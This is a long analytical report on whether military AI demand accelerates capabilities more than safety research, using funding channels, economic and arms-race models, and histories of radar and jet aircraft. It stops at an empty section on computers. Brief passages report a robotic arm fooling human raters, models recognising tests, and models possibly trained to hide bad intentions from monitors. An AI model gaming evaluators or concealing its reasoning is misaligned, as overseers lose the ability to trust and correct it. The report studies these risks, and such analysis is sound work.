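# Will Military Demand Speed Up AI Capabilities Faster Than AI Safety?

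## What the question asks and how military money reaches a technology

Military demand for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of armed forces' research contracts and purchases, and the conditions they attach to both. This demand is growing, and its effect on the technology is disputed. Armed forces want more capable systems, which pushes AI capabilities forward. They also want systems that work when soldiers depend on them, which might advance research that makes AI dependable or safe. The question is whether capabilities or this research will speed up more.

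The question is pressing in late 2026 because armed forces now fight with commercial AI. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. In May the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to a June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Congress is settling the fiscal 2027 budget, and the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends more money than the president requested for several areas, including drones, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations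 Bill, 2027*. Ayoub (2026) warned in *The Business of Military AI* that such spending without safeguards could lead to deaths and the loss of civil liberties. But Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend.

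### Capability, reliability, robustness and safety

In an invented example, an army orders a target-recognition system for its drones. The specification requires the system to detect at least 98% of vehicles of one armoured model in infrared video, by day or night, and to mark every such vehicle inside a designated zone as hostile. The officers who wrote the specification knew that only the enemy drove that model. Two years later, an ally buys the same model and drives 50 of the vehicles into the zone. The system detects 49 and marks them as hostile, and the drones attack.

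Capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not it does it dependably or as intended. This system can pick out a vehicle from the air. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and the system met the army's requirement of 49 out of 50. Robustness is keeping up performance when conditions differ from those the system was built for, including under attack. The system would also have been robust if it had scored as well in a sandstorm thicker than any in its trials. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and the system was never safe, because the requirement was wrong. Its reliability made the disaster worse, because a recogniser that missed half the vehicles would have spared 25 crews. Weapons are meant to cause some harm, so somebody has to decide beforehand which harm is unacceptable.

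Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied software and accidents for some 40 years, has found disasters of this type to be common. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. None of the hundreds she had examined came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. One of her examples is a weapon controller, human or computer, that mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. Testing does not catch such errors, because a test compares the software with its requirements. Engineers call that comparison verification, and they use validation to mean checking that they have built the right system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that both checks usually look at components under assumed conditions, and neither generally captures how the whole system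 behaves in use.

Leveson's cases are mostly conventional programs with written requirements. A system that learns from examples adds a difficulty because its makers may not know exactly which rule it has learned. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore sets three conditions for any claim that an AI system is reliable: a definition of failure, stated limits of operation, and documented evidence. High scores on the usual capability tests do not meet these conditions, because the scores do not measure how likely the system is to perform correctly and consistently without unacceptable side effects.

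Reliability and safety can also conflict. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a nuclear bomb, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make detonation less likely when someone orders it. The army in the invented case could have told its drones to hold fire whenever a vehicle's owner was in doubt, and they would have failed more missions but killed fewer allies. It could also have kept a mediocre recogniser and had an officer with a current map of friendly positions check each target before the weapon fired. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues more generally that unreliable AI outputs need not endanger anyone if the surrounding system stops them from becoming hazards. Unreliability can still be dangerous in itself, as when a recogniser fires on random shapes. By Leveson's account, reliability was once a good proxy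 for safety because most accidents began with a broken part.

### The official American definitions

The US government now has its own terms for these properties. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and directs agencies to prioritize research on those four properties.

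| Term | Definition in the memorandum | Nearest work in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Verifying that a system meets its specification |
| Robustness | Keeping up "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even those the system was not meant for | Resistance to unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks |
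| Steerability | "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it works towards chosen goals | Alignment: getting a system to pursue the goals its makers specify |
| Controllability | Being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to step in when something needs correcting | Monitoring, overrides and off-switches |

The memorandum's terms overlap considerably with safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing risks; specifying, designing and verifying systems; controlling systems after they are built; and making society resilient to failures that still occur. The memorandum's terms cover much of the work on design and control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists, under control, new techniques for very powerful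 systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. The official definition of controllability is broad enough to include that research, but a dashboard and an off-switch would also meet it.

The largest gap concerns the objectives. Steerability means pursuing "a given set of objectives", and none of the four terms addresses whether those objectives are good. The terms also omit much of risk assessment, such as tools for outside audits, and all of societal resilience. The memorandum does not define safety either, although its wording for reliability and robustness nearly matches definitions published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards body. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reprints those definitions from an international standard, and on the same page it defines safe systems as those that do not, under defined conditions,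 lead to a state where "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

Despite this omission, the White House names precise operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of military AI, and it requires lawful use. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the standard generously in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz. On his reading, a system must be secure and pass tests before use, and its operators must monitor it as it runs and be able to cut it off as soon as it misbehaves. The hypothetical target recogniser could still meet all of these requirements. It met its specification and pursued the objective its owners gave it, and an operator could have switched it off after the first strike.

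How much of this work counts as safety depends on how the field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. By that definition, improving a recogniser is safety research if the engineer wants to spare civilians, but not if the aim is to hit more tanks. Kroll and colleagues object that many approaches labelled AI safety confuse safety with better functionality. A narrower definition avoids some of this problem by limiting AI safety research to work on making AI systems pursue intended goals, stay correctable and avoid serious harm, including harm from very capable systems. Reliability and robustness overlap with that work but need to be counted separately, because otherwise money spent on making a missile more accurate would count as safety spending.

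### Five channels

Research contracts are the most direct way for an armed force to influence a technology. The armed force pays a university or company to work on a problem before any product exists, and so chooses the problem. Part of the benefit may reach others without their paying for it, through publications or researchers who change jobs, which economists call a spillover. Research contracts can support either AI capabilities or safety. The memorandum's research priority could lead to safety work, but only if Congress provides the money and the work serves "mission requirements".

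Procurement, the purchase of finished goods and services, affects technology mostly through firms' expectations. A firm that expects a large order will spend its own money on development in advance, so public money draws in private money, an effect called crowding in. What the firm develops depends on what the buyer rewards, and the White House has told agencies to bring in "the most advanced AI models" quickly, from several vendors. Procurement is easy to overlook in research statistics. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and flight hours. Lackey's company sells such software and wants Congress to fund more of it, but the accounting point does not depend on that interest.

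Military buyers can shape a technology by making technical standards a condition of sale. If a supplier must pass a given test to win a contract, it may build every copy of its product to pass, including those it sells to civilians. The memorandum orders standard methods for test and evaluation, the formal trials by which a military decides whether a system works and is fit for use. These trials are one part of assurance, the evidence and procedures that justify confidence in a system before and during use. Nguyen notes that the previous administration had leading models tested through NIST on a voluntary basis, while the new policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. This gives the tests more force, but passing them is not necessarily good evidence that a system will work safely elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record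 in the KC-46 military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's system differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

Secrecy limits how far the results spread. The memorandum provides for a classified annex and for test methods "at appropriate classification levels". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. A safety technique that stays classified protects only the systems of those with clearance. A classified capability also spreads more slowly, both to rivals and to the public. Secrecy therefore reduces the spillover from both safety and capabilities work, and the balance depends on what officials choose to classify.

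The last channel is competition for skilled people and computing power. The supply of both grows slowly, so a large new buyer takes some of them from other users and raises their price. Public money can then reduce private research, an effect called crowding out. The memorandum calls for special pay to hire AI specialists, a reserve of outside experts, and a plan for high-security computing facilities. Specialists are already hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, reports complaints from federal agencies that they struggle to get technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Such competition affects small fields most. If the military hires ten people from a speciality of one hundred, it takes a tenth of the workforce, compared with a thousandth in a field of ten thousand.

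### Three meanings of "faster"

In the simplest sense, military demand speeds up AI capabilities faster than AI safety if more than half of the money it adds goes to capabilities.

A second meaning is proportional growth. Safety research starts from a much smaller base, so a modest sum can expand it by a large percentage. The third meaning is whether safety work keeps pace with what the systems require. More powerful systems may need more safety work, so the field can grow rapidly and still fall behind.

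The proportional meaning gives an exact test. Let C be existing spending on capabilities and S existing spending on safety. Military demand adds a sum M, of which a fraction s, the safety share, goes to safety research. Safety spending then grows by sM/S and capability spending by (1 − s)M/C. Safety grows faster if

sM/S > (1 − s)M/C.

M appears on both sides and cancels. Multiplying by S and C gives sC > (1 − s)S, and moving the terms in s to one side gives s(S + C) > S. So the condition is

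s > S/(S + C).

The right-hand side is the share that safety already has. New money makes safety grow proportionally faster than capabilities only if a larger share of that money goes to safety. The size of the new budget affects how far apart the two growth rates are, but not which is higher.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $95 billion on capabilities and $5 billion on safety, and armed forces add $20 billion. The threshold is 5/100, or 5 percent.

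| Safety share of new money (invented) | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Growth of safety | Growth of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 billion | 19.6 billion | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 1 billion | 19 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 2 billion | 18 billion | 40% | 19% |
| 60% | 12 billion | 8 billion | 240% | 8% |

If 10 percent of the new money goes to safety, capabilities receive nine times as much, but safety spending grows about twice as fast. It would then be correct to say both that the military is mainly funding capabilities and that it is a boon to safety.

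Judging safety spending by whether it is adequate can reverse the verdict again. Suppose existing systems needed $8 billion of safety work before the new money arrived, leaving the field $3 billion short. If 10 percent of the new money goes to safety, safety spending rises to $7 billion and capability spending to $113 billion. If the need for safety work grows in proportion to capability spending, it reaches about $9.5 billion and the shortfall narrows to $2.5 billion. If it grows with the square of capability spending, it reaches $11.3 billion and the shortfall widens to $4.3 billion. Both growth rules are guesses, and the answer depends on which is closer to the truth.

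The test's result also depends on the baseline and on how private investors respond. If 1 percent of existing military AI spending goes to safety and 5 percent of the world's does, new military money with a 3 percent safety share raises the military's percentage but lowers the world's. If every new military dollar for capabilities draws in another from investors, and a dollar for safety draws in none, the threshold in the invented example rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

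### Why spending is not progress

These calculations all compare spending, but money buys progress at different rates. When there are too few researchers to hire, some of it only raises salaries. Returns may also diminish faster in one field than in the other. To illustrate with invented exponents, capability progress in the earlier 10 percent case might rise with the 0.8 power of spending and safety progress with the 0.3 power. Safety spending would then grow by 40 percent and safety progress by about 11 percent, while capabilities would advance by 15 percent with less than half as much growth in spending.

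Some safety spending may not reduce harm. Kroll and colleagues describe "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning model audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce harm. They also argue that incentives tend to draw effort away from risk assessment and towards functionality, because organisations see safety work as a cost and a source of delay. Their evidence comes from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often safety money is wasted, but they do show that an organisation can go ahead with a launch even when it has safety procedures and people who know of the danger.

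## What economic and arms-race models predict

The companies that receive military money and the officials who spend it determine how much goes to safety work. Economists and political scientists have modelled such choices, and four kinds of model are relevant to military AI. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what a buyer can observe and how much safety work slows a project. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI, so the models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for forecasting.

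### Research follows the larger market

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed the theory of directed technical change to explain why inventors work on some technologies and neglect others. The theory assumes that firms choose research for profit. Developing an invention costs the same whether the firm sells ten copies or ten million, so firms favor research that will lead to large sales. Gertz and Kilcrease, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expect the same of AI companies, writing in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that companies direct their research to match commercial incentives.

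Suppose a method for making an AI model admit when it is unsure costs $60 million to develop. Civilian customers would pay an extra $40 million for it in total, and an army would pay an extra $30 million, so the firm needs both to justify the work. If the army would rather spend its $30 million on faster attack planning, the firm drops the method and may develop faster attack planning instead. The theory therefore predicts that military demand speeds up whatever the military pays extra for. Military demand should have the most influence on products with few civilian buyers, such as target recognition. It should have less influence on general-purpose models, because industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, according to CNAS.

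In Acemoglu's theory, scarcity also attracts research, because scarce goods command high prices. If customers can easily replace one good with another, the larger market attracts more research. If they need both together, like engines and brakes, research shifts to whichever is scarcer. Armies that accept extra capability in place of safety will therefore mostly get capability, but if they can't use a capable system until it is safe, safety becomes the profitable thing to work on.

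### Contractors work on what buyers measure

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled contracts that cover several tasks. They assumed that a buyer can measure some tasks better than others, and that effort spent on one task leaves less for the rest. A strong reward for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one, even if the buyer values it more.

In an invented example, an army hires a firm with 100 engineers to build a drone. If x engineers work on speed and range, and y work on safety, the drone is worth 6√x + 8√y million dollars to the army. The square roots mean that each extra engineer on a task adds less value than the one before. The army can measure speed and range at a test site, but it cannot measure safety well.

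| Contract | Engineers on speed and range | Engineers on safety | Value to the army ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army assigns every engineer itself | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Bonus for speed and range only | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Flat fee, for which the firm assigns half its engineers and splits them evenly | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| Bonus for speed and range, plus a test that rewards half the value of safety | 69 | 31 | 94 |

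In this model, the army cares more about safety than speed, but paying a bonus for speed gets it no safety. It would do better to pay a flat fee, even if it got only half the effort. An imperfect safety test recovers most of the loss, provided that engineers can pass it only by making the drone safer.

AI systems often break that condition. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, describes a robotic arm trained on human ratings to grasp objects. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching. More recent models can also recognise tests. On some of Anthropic's 2025 evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Officials can make this worse by rejecting models that reveal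 bad intentions in their written reasoning, because developers may then train the models to stop writing such intentions down.

The multitask model predicts that capabilities will gain most wherever contracts reward speed, as the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does. It also predicts different outcomes for reliability and safety. Testers can count failures under given conditions, so reliability may improve along with speed and range. Work on rare disasters and unwanted goals would suffer because these seldom show up in trials. Companies face similar pressure even without military contracts. *Off Target* finds that hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible measures of model superiority. Outsiders can hardly judge, however, whether a company's alignment work is adequate.

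### Rivals cut safety when the race is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team regards a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster.

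Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower's expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it accepts defeat. The follower therefore gives up if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 40 percent when the leader is 0.6 ahead and 90 percent when it is 0.1 ahead.

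What the teams know also matters. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Range of skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind skimps on precautions, and so do two teams that know they are close. The danger falls when teams differ more in skill, since skimping then has less effect on who wins. It also falls when teams are less afraid of a rival winning. Military demand could increase the danger in two ways. A defence ministry probably fears a rival's victory more than a company does, and funding for a lagging country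 or firm narrows the gap in skill.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states for a dangerous military technology, in which luck can let the state with the lower score win. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead counts. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 99 percent chance if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless decisiveness is high, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, because many states discover that they are too far apart for competing to be worthwhile. On this account, military secrecy about AI progress adds to the danger in most races, but could reduce it where a tiny lead would settle the outcome.

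The follower's behaviour is less certain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a moderately hostile or weak follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the gap between leader and follower as essential, because a leading state can pause from a position of strength while a trailing one is tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. However, they were playing a simplified game and were not accountable to military leaders or legislators.

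All these results depend on safety slowing development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Each side values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and if alignment slows the growth of capability, both sides cut alignment to the lowest workable level. CNAS cites company figures that put safety guardrails at 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of running leading models, which is noticeable but far from the one-for-one trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real military competition also has no single finish line, and states can respond to each other as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for such responses between firms whose research adds to a shared risk of disaster.

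### Cheaper safety can buy more speed

Better safety research may not reduce the risk from AI, even if it makes safety cheaper. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), illustrates this with a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align. Every company learns of it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

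Safety improvements can lead people to take more risk, as when drivers go faster in safer cars. Suppose a fleet of drones loses one aircraft in every 1,000 flights at a certain speed, and its commander accepts that rate. If better collision avoidance halves the losses at any given speed, the commander can keep the same speed and lose half as many drones, or fly faster until losses return to one in 1,000. In the second case, the safety research makes the drones faster but no safer. This outcome is possible but not inevitable. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes safety research as plausibly extremely important, but argues that technical work alone may not be enough.

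Military money can also make research inputs cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this for computing power. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety:

p = B·X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = A·X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>·p<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how strongly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c<sup>α − θβ</sup>. More computing for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is less than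 α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 9 to 1, and cheap computing quadruples both inputs. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 12.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, even though the developer puts four times as much into safety.

The result changes if only one developer gets the subsidy. A small subsidy can reduce safety by making the race tighter. A very large one puts the favoured developer far enough ahead to be careful, and Jensen and colleagues found that this can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. A military that splits its money among several comparable vendors would get less of this benefit, but it would avoid depending on one company, whose mistakes would affect every system it supplied.

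### Developing protective technology first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up beneficial and protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Comparing growth rates can miss this order. Even if safety research doubles in a decade, the growth does not help if the decisive method arrives a year after the system that needed it.

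Time itself therefore matters for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-sided race in which safety knowledge accumulates as 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>, where e is now the mathematical constant, τ is time and λ is the rate of learning. If this is read as the chance of having solved the safety problem, a rate of 0.2 a year gives 63 percent after five years. If military demand halves the time available, the chance falls to 39 percent. Restoring it to 63 percent requires learning twice as fast, which takes more than twice the safety investment because returns to that spending diminish in the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that competition draws both human and AI labour from safety research into capabilities.

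*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a related policy of directing research towards technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Armed forces could contribute by funding defences before the corresponding weapons, such as tools that repair software flaws before tools that exploit them. But the same knowledge often serves both purposes, and a buyer who feels better protected may field dangerous systems sooner, as the drone commander did with better collision avoidance.

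### Weapons that commanders do not trust

The race models treat safety as a cost, but a fourth model treats it as part of performance. An officer will not send an unpredictable weapon into battle near friendly troops, so a supplier has to make the weapon trustworthy before it is worth much. In the notation of Jensen and colleagues, θ is then close to zero or negative. They give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless the cars are capable and safe.

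*Off Target* applies this reasoning to military AI. Until recently, models were too weak for important military work, so capability limited their use. As they improve, trust becomes the limit. If an AI planner can do 90 percent of a headquarters' tasks but the commander trusts it with only a tenth of those, it does 9 percent of the work. Making it capable of every task would raise that to 10 percent, while doubling the fraction the commander entrusts to it would raise it to 18 percent. In such a case, Acemoglu's theory predicts that research will go to the scarcer of the two, which is trust, so military demand would speed up the work that earns it.

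However, a system can earn trust without deserving it. The target recogniser that fired on an ally's vehicles had met its specification, and its commander had good reason to trust it. A misaligned model may likewise perform well in every test and fail only in conditions that nobody tried. Commanders may also use a system before it has earned their trust. *Off Target* notes that pressure to loosen restrictions grows with capability, because a more capable system gains more from wider access to data and command networks. And a weapon that endangers foreign civilians, or contributes to a catastrophe years later, may still be useful to the officer who fires it.

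### Are military buyers more cautious?

Gertz and Kilcrease, writing for CNAS, make the most direct case that military customers will pay for safety. They expect businesses to be more cautious than consumers because businesses must satisfy regulators and protect their reputations. They think governments will probably be more cautious still, especially in military work, where Gertz and Kilcrease foresee "zero tolerance" for unpredictable systems. A government also bears more of the harm from a catastrophe than any other customer. It can include safety requirements in its contracts. Other buyers may copy those requirements, and suppliers can advertise the government's approval to cautious businesses.

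The evidence for this is thin. Gertz and Kilcrease relied on published research and dozens of confidential interviews, but they do not show that military buyers chose safer products. They support their claim of zero tolerance by citing *Off Target*, which argues that many national security tasks leave little room for error. Officials may still buy systems that are not good enough for those tasks, as Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests.

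In the multitask model, a buyer's caution works only if the buyer can assess safety. The army in the numerical example valued safety more than speed and still got no safety. CNAS acknowledges a similar problem among businesses, which struggle to compare AI products using the safety information that developers publish. It recommends that government buyers acquire the expertise to evaluate systems themselves. Until they do, a cautious official can refuse to buy but has trouble picking the safer of two products.

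A different objection from race models is that caution can favour speed, because an officer who fears defeat more than accidents will take risks with safety to avoid losing. Opinions among American national security professionals are consistent with this. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed them between April and July for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), and 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most also put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership, but the country continues to pursue it. The survey is weak evidence about purchasing because its respondents included former officials and retired officers, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported it.

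*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that talk of an arms race has already lowered the safety thresholds for military AI. It blames AI companies and safety organisations for replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones. CNAS also concedes that a government may press companies to remove guardrails, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The cautious-buyer argument is therefore most convincing for reliability, since a weapon that jams or misses harms its owner immediately and visibly, and least convincing for harms that fall on other people or come much later.

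### Facts that would separate the models

Contract metrics are the easiest evidence to check. If militaries start paying for safety tests and suppliers respond with more safety research, the market-size theory gains support. If the tested qualities improve while untested ones deteriorate, the multitask model fits better. A race model predicts that suppliers will cut safety work on news that a rival is catching up, even if their contracts stay the same. If trust is the real limit, we would expect delivered systems to sit unused and suppliers to spend their own money making them dependable.

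In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents and bargain with the developer over its fee. The developer may invest too little in safety because the fee returns only part of the benefit of extra safety, but competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Making the developer liable for accidents gives similar results, presumably because the two sides adjust the fee.

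Military AI often passes through a similar chain, from a developer to a contractor to an army. Tsoy's model covers minor errors rather than catastrophes, but it gives a reason to look for harms that nobody in the chain pays for. If a drone crashes, the army loses money and can recover it from the supplier through the contract. If the drone kills foreign civilians, the supplier may never have to pay, so safety work would probably concentrate on preventing crashes.

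The effect of military demand also depends on whether a buyer can measure safety at the time of purchase, which remains to be established. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers may find out which developers ignored precautions and refuse their products. Developers otherwise share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed while its one rival plays safe. The faster developer's share rises from a half to two-thirds, but it gets nothing if customers find out. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, skipping them is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. An army would therefore need tests that catch more than a quarter of such developers to make safety the more profitable choice.

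## Case histories of capability: radar, aircraft, computers and early AI

Armed forces paid for the early development of many technologies that civilians now use. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) credits military research and orders with a leading part in six American industries: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. If he is right, military demand could bring AI capabilities forward by years. The histories of radar, jet aircraft, computers, integrated circuits and early AI allow a rough check, because in each case we know something about what the military paid, its share of the market and how far others got without its money.

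### Radar

Radar locates a distant object by bouncing radio waves off it. An American naval researcher named Hyland came across the effect by accident while measuring navigation beams near an airfield, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. His meter kept wavering, and he realised that passing aeroplanes were reflecting some of the energy. Britain and Germany also developed radar in the 1930s.

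Early radar sets used long waves and needed huge aerials. The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial, so a beam about 6 degrees wide needs a 15-metre aerial if the waves are 1.5 metres long. Waves of 10 centimetres need only a 1-metre aerial, which fits in the nose of an aircraft. In 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, working for the British navy, built the cavity magnetron, which produced such short waves at high power. A British mission took one to the United States that autumn.

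In November 1940 a new civilian agency for war research opened the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to exploit the magnetron. It began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000. An encyclopedia entry, *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, puts the total value of its contracts at $106.8 million, about a fifth of what the agency and its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), spent on all research. By 1945 the American armed forces were practically the only customer for radar and had bought more than $3 billion worth, nearly 30 times the cost of the laboratory.

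Radar research later gave civilians air traffic control, weather radar, safer shipping and the microwave oven. It also added to knowledge of materials. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes how the Radiation Laboratory supported physicists at Purdue University who studied germanium, the material used in the first transistors.

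Radar would almost certainly have appeared without the American programme, since several countries invented it separately. In 1940, two Soviet engineers published a magnetron design similar to the British one. But nearly everybody who paid for this work feared bombers or warships, and it is hard to name a civilian customer who would have spent a tenth as much. Money alone was not enough. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study that the Pentagon later released, attributes Germany's difficulties to competing agencies that communicated poorly, and the slow American start before the war to a similar lack of central direction.

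The programme also took scientists away from other work. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD had engaged 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Nobody knows what they would have discovered otherwise. Several companies refused OSRD's first contracts, under which they would move their best researchers onto government problems and the government would decide who owned the inventions. OSRD then let most firms keep their patents in return for a free military licence. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, consider parts of OSRD's approach still useful in a crisis, but caution against generalising from that war to other settings.

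### Jet aircraft

Private investors paid for much of the earliest work on jet engines. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, patented a design in 1930, failed to interest the Air Ministry, and found private backers in 1936. In Germany the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel employed Hans von Ohain, whose engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939. Governments took over once war began. Ruttan thinks that piston engines had reached their limits by the late 1930s and that the groundwork for jets was already well advanced, but that airlines would have adopted jets much more slowly without research in the Second World War and orders in the Korean War.

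Ruttan's main example is the Boeing 707. Boeing's engineers considered a jet airliner in the late 1940s but doubted that initial sales would cover its development. Ruttan says an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel B-52 bombers solved this problem. But the prospect of a military order had already led Boeing to spend about $16 million of its own money on a prototype that could lead to either a tanker or an airliner. The prototype flew in July 1954, shortly before the Air Force placed its order. The Air Force eventually bought more than 700 of the tankers, known as the KC-135, and Boeing sold roughly 1,000 of the 707 and a smaller variant.

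Boeing's rival Douglas had no tanker contract and developed its DC-8 airliner at its own expense. The DC-8 entered service in September 1959, 11 months after the 707, so the tanker order seems to have gained Boeing about a year. Military demand as a whole probably brought jet airliners forward by more than that, because the first versions of both airliners used an engine that Pratt & Whitney had developed for military aircraft. Britain already had a jet airliner, the Comet, in service in 1952, but fatal crashes from metal fatigue grounded it two years later.

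In 1965 Lockheed beat Boeing in a competition to build the C-5, a giant military transport. Ruttan writes that Boeing developed its losing design into the 747, but Joe Sutter, who led the design of the 747, rejected that story and described the airliner as a new aircraft. The competition contributed more clearly to a new type of engine, which had a large fan at the front that pushed most of the air around the hot core instead of through it. Thrust depends on the mass of air times the speed the engine adds to it, while the energy needed depends on the mass times the square of that speed. For an engine at rest, moving twice as much air half as fast therefore gives the same thrust for half the energy.

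General Electric won the contract for the C-5's engines and later sold a civilian version. Pratt & Whitney lost, but based the 747's engine on the work it had done. Lockheed built 131 C-5s, while Boeing built more than 1,500 747s. A civilian route to large engines also existed, but it was slower and bankrupted the firm that took it. Rolls-Royce developed its large engine mainly for the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner that entered service in 1972, two years after the 747, and the British government had to rescue the company.

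### Computers

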